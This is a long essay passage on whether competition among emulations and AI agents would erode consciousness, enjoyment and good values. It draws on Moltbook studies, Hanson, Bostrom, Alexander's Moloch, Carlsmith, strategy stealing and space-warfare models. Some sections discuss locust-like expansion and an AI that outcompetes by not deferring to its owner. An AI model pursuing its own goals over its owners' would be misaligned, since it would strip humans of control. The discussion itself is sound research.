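The most famous examples of ideas spreading among AI agents come from Moltbook, an online forum for agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence that AI systems were developing their own culture.

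In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) checked who had started these trends. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design prompted one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

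Posting times are an indirect measure, since a person can also control an agent that posts at regular intervals. Li found some support for the measure when a security breach closed Moltbook for 44 hours and agents needed new credentials to return. Accounts with irregular posting times made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook. They found several attempts, but none was very successful, and their own memes failed to spread through posts on a local imitation of the site.

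There is better evidence for smaller effects. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that early hostile posts significantly increased conflict in later replies, though agents rarely escalated a quarrel. After an agent's post received many votes, the agent's later posts moved further from its stated persona. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes other research in which the persona file influenced agents much more than social feedback did. But if half the accounts had human help, some of the apparent contagion may have been between people rather than agents.

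### Competition between cultures

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson give a more hopeful account of human culture than Blackmore does. They argue that people tend to copy the majority and punish those who break its rules, so neighbouring groups can keep different norms for a long time. Groups whose norms help them cooperate then win wars, attract migrants or get imitated by other groups. A creed that weakens its hosts may take over one group, but that group will lose ground to others, as the converted population did in the invented example.

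This works only if groups compete faster than harmful ideas pass between them. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that a useful norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by one group replacing another. Firms or cities of emulations might fail and be replaced in weeks. But messages between them would also travel faster, so they might be less isolated from harmful ideas than New Guinea villages separated by mountains were.

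Henrich (2004) modelled how a population can lose even useful knowledge when learners imitate the most skilled person they know but usually do a little worse. In a large population, a few learners surpass the person they imitate, by luck or insight, and others then imitate them. In a small population, this happens too rarely to make up for the errors. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Copying an emulation would preserve its skills exactly. But a million copies of Ada might produce fewer new ideas than a million different people, so a large lineage could still have some of the problems of a small population.

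Selection for good learners doesn't ensure that what they learn is useful either. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, examined how far natural selection on ways of learning limits what a culture can contain. In his best-known model, some individuals work things out for themselves and others copy. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 and working it out takes effort worth 3, which leaves individual learners with 7. Copiers do better at first because they skip the effort. As they become common, more of them copy one another's outdated behaviour, and they stop spreading when their average falls to 7, the same as everyone would get if nobody copied.

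### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson accepts that competition between cultures once removed harmful norms, but he thinks it has nearly stopped. In a 2024 talk, outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he argued that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last few centuries, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into one shared by the world's elites. Famine and war now destroy few cultures, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

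Norms therefore keep changing while hardly anything removes the bad changes, so Hanson expects them to become steadily less adaptive, a process he calls cultural drift. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift* he describes a theory that people mostly copy their values and norms from others instead of working out which are best, which makes it hard for individuals to correct the drift. His main example is low fertility. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that fast-growing groups could replace today's dominant culture, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. A group that doubled every 20 years would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. But Hanson thinks the winners would become rich and peaceful, and their norms would then drift too.

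Some readers of Hanson's blog doubt that the evidence supports such a general theory. One pointed out that low fertility was the only harmful trend he had identified, and asked why it should matter for AI systems. Hanson replied that drift should produce many kinds of maladaptive behaviour, so we should expect other harmful trends. This follows from his theory but isn't independent evidence for it. Another reader thought that much of what Hanson calls drift is a change from irrational norms to rational ones, which became possible once societies no longer needed the old norms to survive.

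Fast copying would remove one cause of drift. Hanson says that differences in fertility take centuries to select against cultures with bad norms, but differences in copying could do it within weeks. This selection would act only on norms that affected copying, and only while lineages differed in those norms. If every lineage had adopted the same harmful custom, or if most minds came from one template, there would be no better-adapted minds to replace them.

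Hanson and his critics also mean different things by a bad norm. A custom of supporting obsolete lineages, or of taking every seventh day off, would count as maladaptive if it reduced copying, even if it made many lives better. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so people who want their lineage to achieve anything in the long run must first keep it adaptive. That is a good reason to give up a custom that would destroy the lineage, but a much weaker reason to give up one that only slows its growth, unless competition is so fierce that slower growth eventually leads to extinction.

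## Could competition remove consciousness and enjoyment?

Keeping up with rivals might force a lineage to give up more than its day of rest. Bostrom fears that competing minds could lose their enjoyment of life and eventually their consciousness, so that they would experience nothing. He describes two futures in which this happens while the economy and technology keep improving.

### The mindless outsourcers

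In one possible future, emulations begin by buying services. One might stop doing her own arithmetic because a specialist module, originally part of somebody else's mind, does it for less. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan her goals and manage her affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so competition favours standardisation. Emulations who insist on doing their own thinking may love it, as some people love growing their own vegetables, but they produce less and gradually lose out.

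How many functions a mind hires out depends on how hard it is to connect the parts. Suppose Ada's mind performs ten functions at $1,000 a year each, and specialists can perform any of them for $600. If connecting each hired function to the rest of her mind costs another $100, she saves $300 per function, so she hires out all ten and her total cost falls to $7,000 a year. But if the connection costs $100 for the first function, $200 for the second and so on, hiring stops saving money after the third, and she keeps the other seven.

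Bostrom accepts that mental modules might be hard to connect. For example, a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this. The human mind may be the best design only for biological brains, whose parts nobody can copy at will or link directly to parts of other brains.

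The scenario also requires that the resulting systems lack consciousness. Bostrom compares them to companies and countries, which can be very complex, though most people believe they have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. If modules replaced all the people, the company might go on trading with nobody there to benefit. He thinks a conscious mind on a computer would matter as much as one in a brain, so he doesn't object to silicon as such.

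### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other future, the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. He lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, parenting and friendship among the things that arguably give human life much of its meaning. A taste for them helped our ancestors but might not help emulations. The most competitive emulations could spend their lives on endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

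This scenario requires that enjoyment add too little to output to justify the resources it uses, which is doubtful for ordinary cheerfulness. In experiments published in 2015, the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi paid people to add up numbers. Those they had first cheered up, for example with a comedy clip, got about 12% more done. Ben needed only a 5% advantage to drive Ada out of business. *Superintelligence 18* also notes that emulations would escape some present causes of misery, such as injury.

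An owner of copied minds might start every copy from a moment when the original person was in a good mood. That would preserve an hour's cheerfulness, but not friendship or parenting, which take years and may contribute nothing to the copy's job.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think that the future environment will favour such minds or that it won't, so we should be agnostic. To answer him, one has to show that consciousness and enjoyment would probably survive, not just describe a way they could.

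### Play and art as signals

People danced, joked and decorated themselves even in the Stone Age, when life was hard, so these habits are not just luxuries of modern wealth. Biologists explain many of them as costly signals, which are displays that are hard to fake because only someone with the advertised quality can produce them. For example, only a fit peacock can carry an extravagant tail, and peahens have evolved to prefer males that have one. If play and art work this way, competition might preserve them, and perhaps also the consciousness that goes with them.

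Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they would multiply by copying. Second, easier forms of proof may replace displays. Generosity might lose its role as a signal if auditors could inspect minds directly, just as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth. Bostrom says future signals might be beautiful or ugly.

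The point about auditors seems to me the most damaging, but it applies best to qualities a client can specify in advance, such as honesty or speed. Someone who wants an original designer may learn more from a strange and funny drawing than from any audit. Art could survive in trades where originality is part of what customers buy.

### Alexander's general argument

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) applies the same worry to every kind of value, in a passage that Ruby and Ravid quote in *Moloch*. He argues that in a competition to maximise one thing, somebody gets a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out. Once every survivor has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage and everybody is worse off. This repeats until there are no other values left to sacrifice.

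Alexander imagines rats that reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. As they multiply, food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then outbreed the artists, and soon the others must give it up too. He and others use the word "slack" for the spare resources that allowed the art.

A blog post called *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. One of Alexander's own examples shows how this might work. A coffee grower discovers a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers ill. Suppose it would earn him $1,000 and do his customers $30,000 of harm. If he cares about their losses 5% as much as his own, he counts the harm as a $1,500 loss and doesn't use the pesticide. But a completely selfish rival would use it and earn the extra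 $1,000, so the grower's slight kindness protects his customers only while he can survive on lower profits.

Another reply to Alexander, also titled *Moloch*, asks whether success requires as much as possible of one quality or at least a little of several. A politician who can win on appearance alone may drop all substance, but one who also needs votes from people who care about substance must keep a little of it. Ada's clients might similarly insist on some tact as well as speed, in which case tact would survive, though perhaps only as much as they insisted on. But this protects only what buyers notice and care about, and most clients couldn't tell whether the mind that drafted a contract enjoyed the work or felt anything at all.

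*Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* discusses the idea that better technology at first increases both competitiveness and the things people value, until society reaches a frontier where it can have more of one only by accepting less of the other. Society is then supposed to slide towards competitiveness. A commenter correctly pointed out that the frontier alone doesn't determine which way society will slide. The pessimistic prediction comes from Alexander's additional claim that those who refuse to give up what they value for competitiveness die out. Whether they do depends on how fierce the competition is.

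### Plankton, diversity and slack

Millidge thinks harsh competition has a much better record than Alexander suggests. Many kinds of plankton coexist despite fierce competition, partly because frequency-dependent selection works against any type that becomes common. Millidge also gives other reasons why species coexist. Improving any one ability eventually brings smaller gains. An organism has limited energy, so being better at one thing usually makes it worse at another. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as predators and parasites.

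This is good evidence against a world of identical minds, but much weaker evidence about experience, since plankton presumably have none. Outsourcing also happens even among diverse species. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthesising organism in the ocean, has lost the gene that would let it break down hydrogen peroxide efficiently, and depends on neighbouring microbes to remove it from the water. In 2012 the biologists Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser argued that microbes often lose functions in this way because relying on others saves resources. Bostrom fears that emulations will do roughly the same.

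Variety does help in one respect, because conscious minds could survive by being the best at just one kind of work. Suppose a conscious mind needs $4 of computing for any job, while unconscious modules need $1 for a routine job and $5 for an unfamiliar one. Modules take over the routine work, and conscious minds keep the unfamiliar jobs. They lose those too if somebody finds a way to do them with modules for $3. More kinds of work would give consciousness more places to survive, but modules could become cheaper in any of them.

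Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack. He says that when selection relaxes, creatures mostly change at random, and most of those changes make them less fit without producing anything we would value. He thinks competition, rather than slack, produced our affection and curiosity.

He may be right about where these drives came from, but people don't use their spare time at random. Someone with a free afternoon can decide to play the violin, even if the drives behind that decision evolved for other purposes. Exact copying would also prevent much of the random decay he describes. An animal species can lose a useless ability as mutations accumulate, but each new copy of a violinist would start out loving music, however useless it was, unless someone changed the copies or stopped making them.

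Even if competition created everything we value, it might later destroy those things. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview from November 2025, Carlsmith compares this to a process that makes small fish, then medium fish, then big fish that eat the others. A medium fish can be glad that the process produced medium fish and still want it to stop there.

### Would intelligent minds be conscious anyway?

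If emulations were never conscious, competition would not be the cause of the loss of consciousness, because the loss would come with the first emulation. Carlsmith thinks computers could support consciousness, though he isn't certain. Suppose you discovered that your brain was a computer made of gold, and someone rebuilt it in silver to run the same program. You would behave as before. You would also go through the same steps when you asked yourself whether you were conscious, and none of those steps would involve checking which metal you were made of.

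He admits that living brains are harder, because their cells may depend so closely on particular molecules that nobody could swap the parts one at a time. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But he thinks people are too quick to conclude from these difficulties that consciousness requires biology.

Consciousness might survive competition. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that it may come with any intelligent mind that can model itself and observe its own thoughts. The winners of a long competition would have to solve hard problems, such as building spaceships, so they would probably have these abilities. In the interview, he added that consciousness seems to affect behaviour, because people talk about it. If it evolved because it helped our ancestors, other minds facing similar problems might develop it too.

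He also gives reasons for doubt. Someone who didn't understand flight might build a machine with wings and a beak that probably wouldn't fly. Similarly, a mind might have many of the features we associate with consciousness but lack the one that matters. Consciousness might also be one of several ways to solve the same problem, or a side effect of how brains happen to work.

Carlsmith's suggestion is more reassuring about whole minds than about their parts. An arithmetic module doesn't need to be aware that it exists, though an executive module may. If so, Bostrom's outsourced economy might contain a few conscious managers and billions of unconscious workers, and therefore far less experience than its size and wealth suggested.

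There may be no definite answer about whether some of these systems are conscious. Carlsmith takes seriously the view that once we know everything about how a mind works physically, no further fact remains about whether it is conscious. If that view is right, we would have to decide which of the mind's features we care about.

Carlsmith is less sure that pleasure would survive competition than that consciousness would. Successful minds would still want things and sometimes get them, which might bring some pleasure. But a mind that stays content after one success may have less drive to pursue the next, and fear, like hope, can motivate. Selection could therefore preserve consciousness but leave most of it unpleasant, in which case its survival would be bad.

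### When usefulness and value come apart

Carlsmith argues that strong selection for one quality tends to eliminate others that used to go with it, so joy, beauty and friendship may not be useful enough to survive. For example, a company that cares only about output gives its staff just enough holiday to keep them productive, and would give them none if it could build workers who didn't need it.

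An imperfect correlation doesn't by itself produce anything so bleak. Suppose a breeder tests a million varied copies of Ada, keeps the most productive one, and finds that output and enjoyment of work have a correlation of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's output would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and her enjoyment would typically be about

0.5 × 4.9 ≈ 2.4

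standard deviations above average. Some other copy enjoys the work far more, but the winner still enjoys it more than about 99% of the million do.

Enjoyment can disappear only if the connection itself breaks. Mexican cavefish, which have lost their eyes, show how this can happen. Their relatives on the surface need eyes to find food and avoid predators, but in a dark cave eyes are useless and still use a lot of energy. Researchers estimated in 2015 that vision takes between 5 and 15% of a young fish's energy at rest, depending on its size.

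In the first emulations, enjoyment and effort would be closely linked, as they are in humans. As engineers altered minds more deeply, they might find a way to keep the effort without the enjoyment, and we could then no longer infer one from the other. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Removing enjoyment might ruin a flexible mind if enjoyment is essential to how it learns and decides. But if enjoyment evolved only because it motivates animals to work, some other way of motivating minds may need less computing.

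Greater intelligence might not prevent the loss, even if there are moral truths that any sufficiently clever mind would discover. Carlsmith compares such truths to mathematics. Selection for power favours minds that are good at mathematics because engineering requires it. But if being wrong about one branch of mathematics made a mind more powerful, enough selection would produce minds that were wrong about it. Similarly, very intelligent minds might come to ignore the value of joy, or recognise it and not act on it, if that gave them an advantage.

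The winners would probably still have very advanced technology. Carlsmith finds little comfort in a universe full of intricate machines, and thinks it matters more whether the minds running them are conscious and how their lives go.

### Are lives at subsistence worth living?

Some conscious minds might not have to compete for work. In his later book, Bostrom suggests that most biological humans could end up living very poorly on their savings. The reading group's post calls this unlikely, because people with some capital should do quite well unless they lose it to theft or trickery, or multiply too fast. Such people could own companies run by unconscious modules and spend the profits enjoying themselves. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink if others reinvested more, but they could keep enough to live on as long as their property was safe.

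Most emulations would have to work, and free copying would keep their wages low. Hanson argues that their lives could still be good. Most people in history have been poor, and he thinks it is a mistake to equate poverty with slavery. Poor emulations might have to work long hours, but they would never have to be hungry, cold, ill or in pain, and their surroundings could look luxurious to us.

A commenter in the reading group objected that minds who cared about such comforts would lose out to minds who thought only about their jobs. The reply was that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. This seems reasonable for a handsome office, since displaying one should take little computing compared with running a brain. It is less convincing for long dinners with friends, which take time that a rival could spend working.

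Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses survey data to argue that people with very little do not enjoy their lives as much as everyone else. But a person can be less satisfied than richer people and still have a life worth living. In 2001 Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener reported interviews with 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, the interviewees were slightly dissatisfied with life as a whole but satisfied with particular parts of it.

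These studies only partly test Hanson's claim. Poor people suffer hunger and disease, which emulations could avoid, so the studies may make emulations' lives look worse than they would be. But even very poor people usually have families, festivals and some idle time, and competition might deprive emulations of all three.

Hanson asks critics to look closely before they reject such a future. He compares them to parents considering disowning a child. Foragers despised farming life and farmers despised industrial life, yet we would advise both to learn about their descendants' lives before condemning them. He wants people to find out what emulations would enjoy and be proud of, and how they would criticize us. If critics still object, he can't confidently tell them they are wrong.

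This is good advice, but selection makes the emulations' own opinion hard to interpret. Suppose only one person in a thousand would think a life of constant work worth living, and only those people agree to be copied. Soon almost every emulation would say that life was good. They might be right, because someone who loves her work may flourish where others would be miserable. But they would say much the same if selection had favoured people who approve of their lives however little they enjoy them.

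One way to check whether competition has removed enjoyment would be to restore an emulation archived before selection began, let her live as the others do for a year, and then ask whether she enjoys that life. She might miss pleasures that the others never cared about, but she would not have been selected for giving a particular answer.

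## Could selection favour minds that destroy or expand at any cost?

Competing minds could use up their resources fighting one another, or expand across space just so that they can expand further, whereas joyless workers would at least produce things that somebody wanted. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates waste that every competitor would like to avoid from competition in which good values are a handicap. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish the two clearly enough.

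### Waste that nobody wants

Negative-sum competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, the usual example, two countries that each spend a fifth of their income on weapons may be no safer than if each had spent a twentieth. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make them easier to keep.

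Someone in an online argument about space settlement offered a simple model. Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of a galaxy and can burn some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. If Ada burns a and Ben burns b, she ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

If both want as much as possible, each burns 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had 1.

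Now suppose Ben cares only about reaching new galaxies, so he burns his entire half. Ada's best response is to burn about 0.21, which leaves her with 0.29 of the first galaxy and wins her 0.29 of the second. Ben takes the other 0.71 and burns it to reach a third. Ada can't offer him a truce he would accept, because he wants to burn galaxies and move on. Carlsmith calls such values locust-like and uses them as his main example of a case where agreement can't help.

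### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks which colonists would lead a wave of settlement that had been spreading for a very long time. In his model, a colony lands at a star, builds up resources there, and launches "seeds" towards stars further out. It chooses how long to wait, how far and fast the seeds fly, and how tough they are. Faster and tougher seeds require more resources, and many seeds are lost on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land gets it. Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a star afterwards.

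The number of seeds that a colony can expect to survive the journey is

G = R/(C × A)

where R is what the colony has available to spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At the leading edge, selection favours the highest average speed, including the time spent waiting at stars, that keeps G at 1 or above. If G were 2, a colony could leave a little earlier or pay for faster seeds, and still expect one of them to survive. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until there is no surplus left, so on average only one of all the seeds that a leading colony launches founds another colony.

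In an example with invented numbers, a new colony has enough resources to launch one seed, its resources double every ten years, and one seed in a thousand survives the 20-year flight to the next star. A colony that waits 200 years can launch about a million seeds and found a thousand colonies. One that waits 100 years can launch about a thousand seeds and found one colony. The lineage with the shorter wait founds fewer colonies at each step, but it advances one star every 120 years instead of every 220. By the hundredth star it is 10,000 years ahead, and it finds every star on its route empty. Its descendants behind the frontier can then wait longer and multiply.

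Leading colonies would also devote enormous resources to making their seeds tougher. If only one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed.

Competition can favour wasteful colonists even if none of them enjoys waste. These colonists start with varied preferences, and those who keep some resources for themselves fall behind those who spend everything on speed. In Hanson's analysis, though, colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that allow only slow growth, so they could leave large quiet regions with a lot of unused material. He also finds that if the danger per light-year is constant, leading colonists wait to launch seeds until growth at their star begins to slow, because until then their resources multiply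 faster if they stay.

Because the waste comes from a race, colonists might agree to go more slowly. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an email answering Wei Dai, Hanson explains that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai agreed that only other colonists in the same area could enforce it. As the cheats' nearest rivals, those colonists would have a motive to stop the cheating, but also to join in.

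In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a lot from selection because genes, creatures and tribes hardly coordinate on large scales. If our descendants successfully coordinated on large scales before they scattered, such predictions might not apply to them.

The amount of selection also depends on the length of each journey. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's short hops produce many generations for selection to act on, while probes sent over very long distances would produce few. A lineage that crosses a billion light-years goes through 100 million generations if each hop is ten light-years, but only ten if each hop is 100 million light-years.

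### Stealing a rival's strategy

Christiano's hopeful argument about patience assumed that people with good values could compete as hard as anyone and use what they gained well afterwards. Christiano (2019) states the idea more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

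The name comes from the mathematics of games in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Carlsmith clarifies the assumption by separating labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. The parents don't need to be good at fighting themselves. Similarly, slow biological humans could own fast emulations or AI systems that worked and fought for human purposes, so human values could survive even if human labour became obsolete.

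Shulman has used similar reasoning against fears about locusts. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people and another only wants to expand. The first can expand nearly as fast as the second, as long as its probes carry instructions to create happy lives later. He suggests that the instructions might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

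In an infinite race, even that delay would matter, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But distant galaxies are receding so quickly that only those within some billions of light-years can ever be reached. Once a civilisation that wants happy people has claimed the last galaxy it can reach, it has no reason to burn it for fuel to go faster.

Shulman's argument gives more reason to think a civilisation can keep its share than to think the total will survive. In the two-galaxy model, Ada could match Ben by burning everything she owns until only one galaxy remains to be won. She would get half of it, but they would have burned all the others. How bad this is depends on how much speed they gain by burning a galaxy.

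### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith thinks strategy stealing can fail in other ways besides locusts. One is that good people may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, like the agent in Hendrycks's example that never breaks the law.

Good people might also be able to use a rival's methods but find that doing so ruins what they were fighting for. A lineage that cares about suffering could keep up with Shulman's superorganisms by also creating and deleting many damaged minds, but its victory would be worth less to it, and if it cares enough, it may prefer to lose.

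Good people may have dependants to protect, such as biological humans, who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures and can't be restored from a backup. A group that wants to keep them alive must spend resources on their safety, and its enemies can threaten them.

Lineages that tolerate value drift have an advantage over those that spend resources preventing it. Suppose Ada's lineage spends 1% of its income on checking that new copies still share its values, and Ben's lineage does not. If that makes Ben's lineage grow 1% faster per round of copying, it goes from 1% of the population to half in about 460 rounds. By then, however, Ben's copies might want almost anything, so his own values may not have spread with them.

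Carlsmith also suggests that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. Minds that don't stop to reflect might also beat more careful ones, even if the unreflective minds are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, if a civilisation spends a million years deciding what it wants before launching probes, others may have already taken the best galaxies.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai adds that people can't steal a strategy they don't understand. If an AI adviser with superhuman foresight must defer to its owner's mistaken preferences, it will do worse than an AI free to pursue its own goals. Christiano agrees that people may not understand or care about the long-term future. He particularly worries that they will hand resources to an AI with bad values because it seems like a good idea at the time.

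A game from the same online argument shows how caring about other people's futures can be a weakness in bargaining. Only one of Ada and Ben can rule. Ada values her own rule at 3 and Ben's at 2, while Ben values his at 3 and hers at 0. Ada moves first, and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying everything, which both value at 0. If she waits, Ben has the same choices, and if he waits too, a coin toss decides who rules.

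Ben would attack, because that is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and the coin toss is worth 1.5. Ada can predict this, so she surrenders without a fight. Surrendering is worth 2 to her, while attacking first is worth 1.8 and waiting for his attack is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. She loses because she thinks Ben's rule would be tolerable, while he thinks hers would be worthless. To copy his strategy, she would have to stop caring what happens if he wins.

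In the discussion after the talk, someone objected that these handicaps could affect either side, since bad agents may also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith admitted that it was slightly unfair to pick whichever rival gave good values the most trouble. That rival might not be among the real competitors. Competitiveness also depends on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

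I think this makes emulations unlikely to start out as pure locusts. Hardly anyone alive wants resources purely for the sake of getting more. Locusts are more likely to emerge gradually. Carlsmith notes that valuing useful things such as growth for their own sake may be an advantage. A lineage that reinvests all its profits to throw a magnificent party in a million years may grow more slowly than one that has forgotten about the party. He admits that such minds might still be intelligent, varied and even conscious, but he would rather prevent them from arising than find out.

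### Can the first to arrive keep a galaxy?

Carlsmith imagines a locust that burns a whole galaxy to go 1% faster. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light takes 1,111 million years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away. A probe travelling 1% faster arrives about 11 million years earlier. The table compares a probe's delay behind a light signal with the kinetic energy it needs per kilogram.

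| Speed (light = 1) | Arrives after light by | Energy needed (0.9 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 111 million years | 1 |
| 0.909 | 100 million years | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 1 million years | 17 |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 years | 54 |

Saving the first 11 million years takes only 8% more energy. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 of the speed of light more than triples the energy and saves less than a million years. Some people in the online argument therefore think that a civilisation could send vast numbers of probes at almost top speed using a tiny share of its resources, and that using more would achieve little. Others reply that it could use the extra resources for more ships or armed escorts instead of speed. The table supports the first group on speed, but it can't show how useful an extra billion ships would be.

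A lead of 11 million years wins the galaxy if whoever settles it first can hold it. If later arrivals can take it by force, the lead matters less, but everyone has to arm against everyone else. Locusts would willingly devote all their resources to weapons, so their neighbours might have to do the same.

Many writers expect space warfare to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory would take far fewer resources than capturing it. Beren Millidge argues for this in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), though he warns that he is not a physicist. He considers two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim it using information that would be five million years out of date when the beam arrived. The attacker could still hit a star or planet, but not habitats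 that keep changing course at random. A heavy projectile could steer as it approached, but at 0.9 of the speed of light it would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defender would have that long to respond and would only need to nudge it off course.

An invasion fleet also has to stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that the ships must carry their own braking fuel, plus more fuel to accelerate that extra mass. Peaceful settlers would have to brake too, but not under attack.

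An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, raises nine objections to Millidge's physics. One of the most serious is that a laser beam spreads out as it travels. By my calculation, visible light from a mirror one kilometre wide would, after travelling 2.5 million light-years, form a spot nearly 200 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To concentrate the beam on a planet, an attacker would need a mirror, or a coordinated array of mirrors, millions of kilometres across. Since long-range lasers mainly help the attacker, this objection may strengthen Millidge's conclusion.

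In reply to Carlsmith's talk, one commenter gives about an 80% chance that space warfare is mostly defence-dominant. On that view, letting locusts compete freely might lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter reasons that whoever reaches resources first can spend a small fraction of them on defence, while an attacker has to send everything across a great distance. But the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks, so a safe civilisation might have to do without them. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this.

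The 20% figure also seems to be based on the assumption that locusts wouldn't reach most empty galaxies first. If they did, they would hold those galaxies permanently, because strong defences would protect their territory as well as anyone else's.

Millidge's argument also depends on enormous distances. Emulations that share a planet or a data centre would be in known locations, and a rival could reach them in a fraction of a second. They might have to survive a much more dangerous period before distance could protect them.

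### Parasites made of code

Nobody can observe competition between galaxies, but biologists and computer scientists have watched programs compete for computer memory. The ecologist Thomas Ray started his Tierra experiments around 1990 with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Random changes altered its descendants, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

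Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbouring program's instead. Being shorter, they copied themselves faster, but when they became too common there were not enough hosts and their numbers fell. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to make a parasite's processor copy the host. After these hosts had driven the parasites out, programs evolved that could copy themselves only with help from similar neighbours, and then cheats evolved that exploited the helpers.

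Exploitation kept returning in Tierra, but it never took over completely because every exploiter needed something to exploit. The parasites also did little direct harm, since they read a host's code without damaging it and mainly competed with it for space. A locust doesn't depend on its victims' survival, because it can use the matter they were made of.

Later experiments suggest that exploitation can have useful effects. In 2014 Luis Zaman and colleagues used a system called Avida to let programs evolve alongside parasites that took processing time from their hosts. The hosts evolved more complex abilities than similar programs that evolved without parasites. Self-copying may also be hard to avoid. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with many short random programs and repeatedly joined pairs, ran them and separated them. Although nothing rewarded copying, programs that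 copied themselves emerged and took over in about 40% of runs in one of their systems.

In January 2026 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues published an experiment that selected directly for destruction. They used Core War, a game from the 1980s in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model wrote programs to defeat all the earlier winners. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike. Strong selection for destroying rivals therefore seems to produce general skill at it. But the game rewards only outlasting opponents, whereas emulations could also earn a living by trade.

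### Spite

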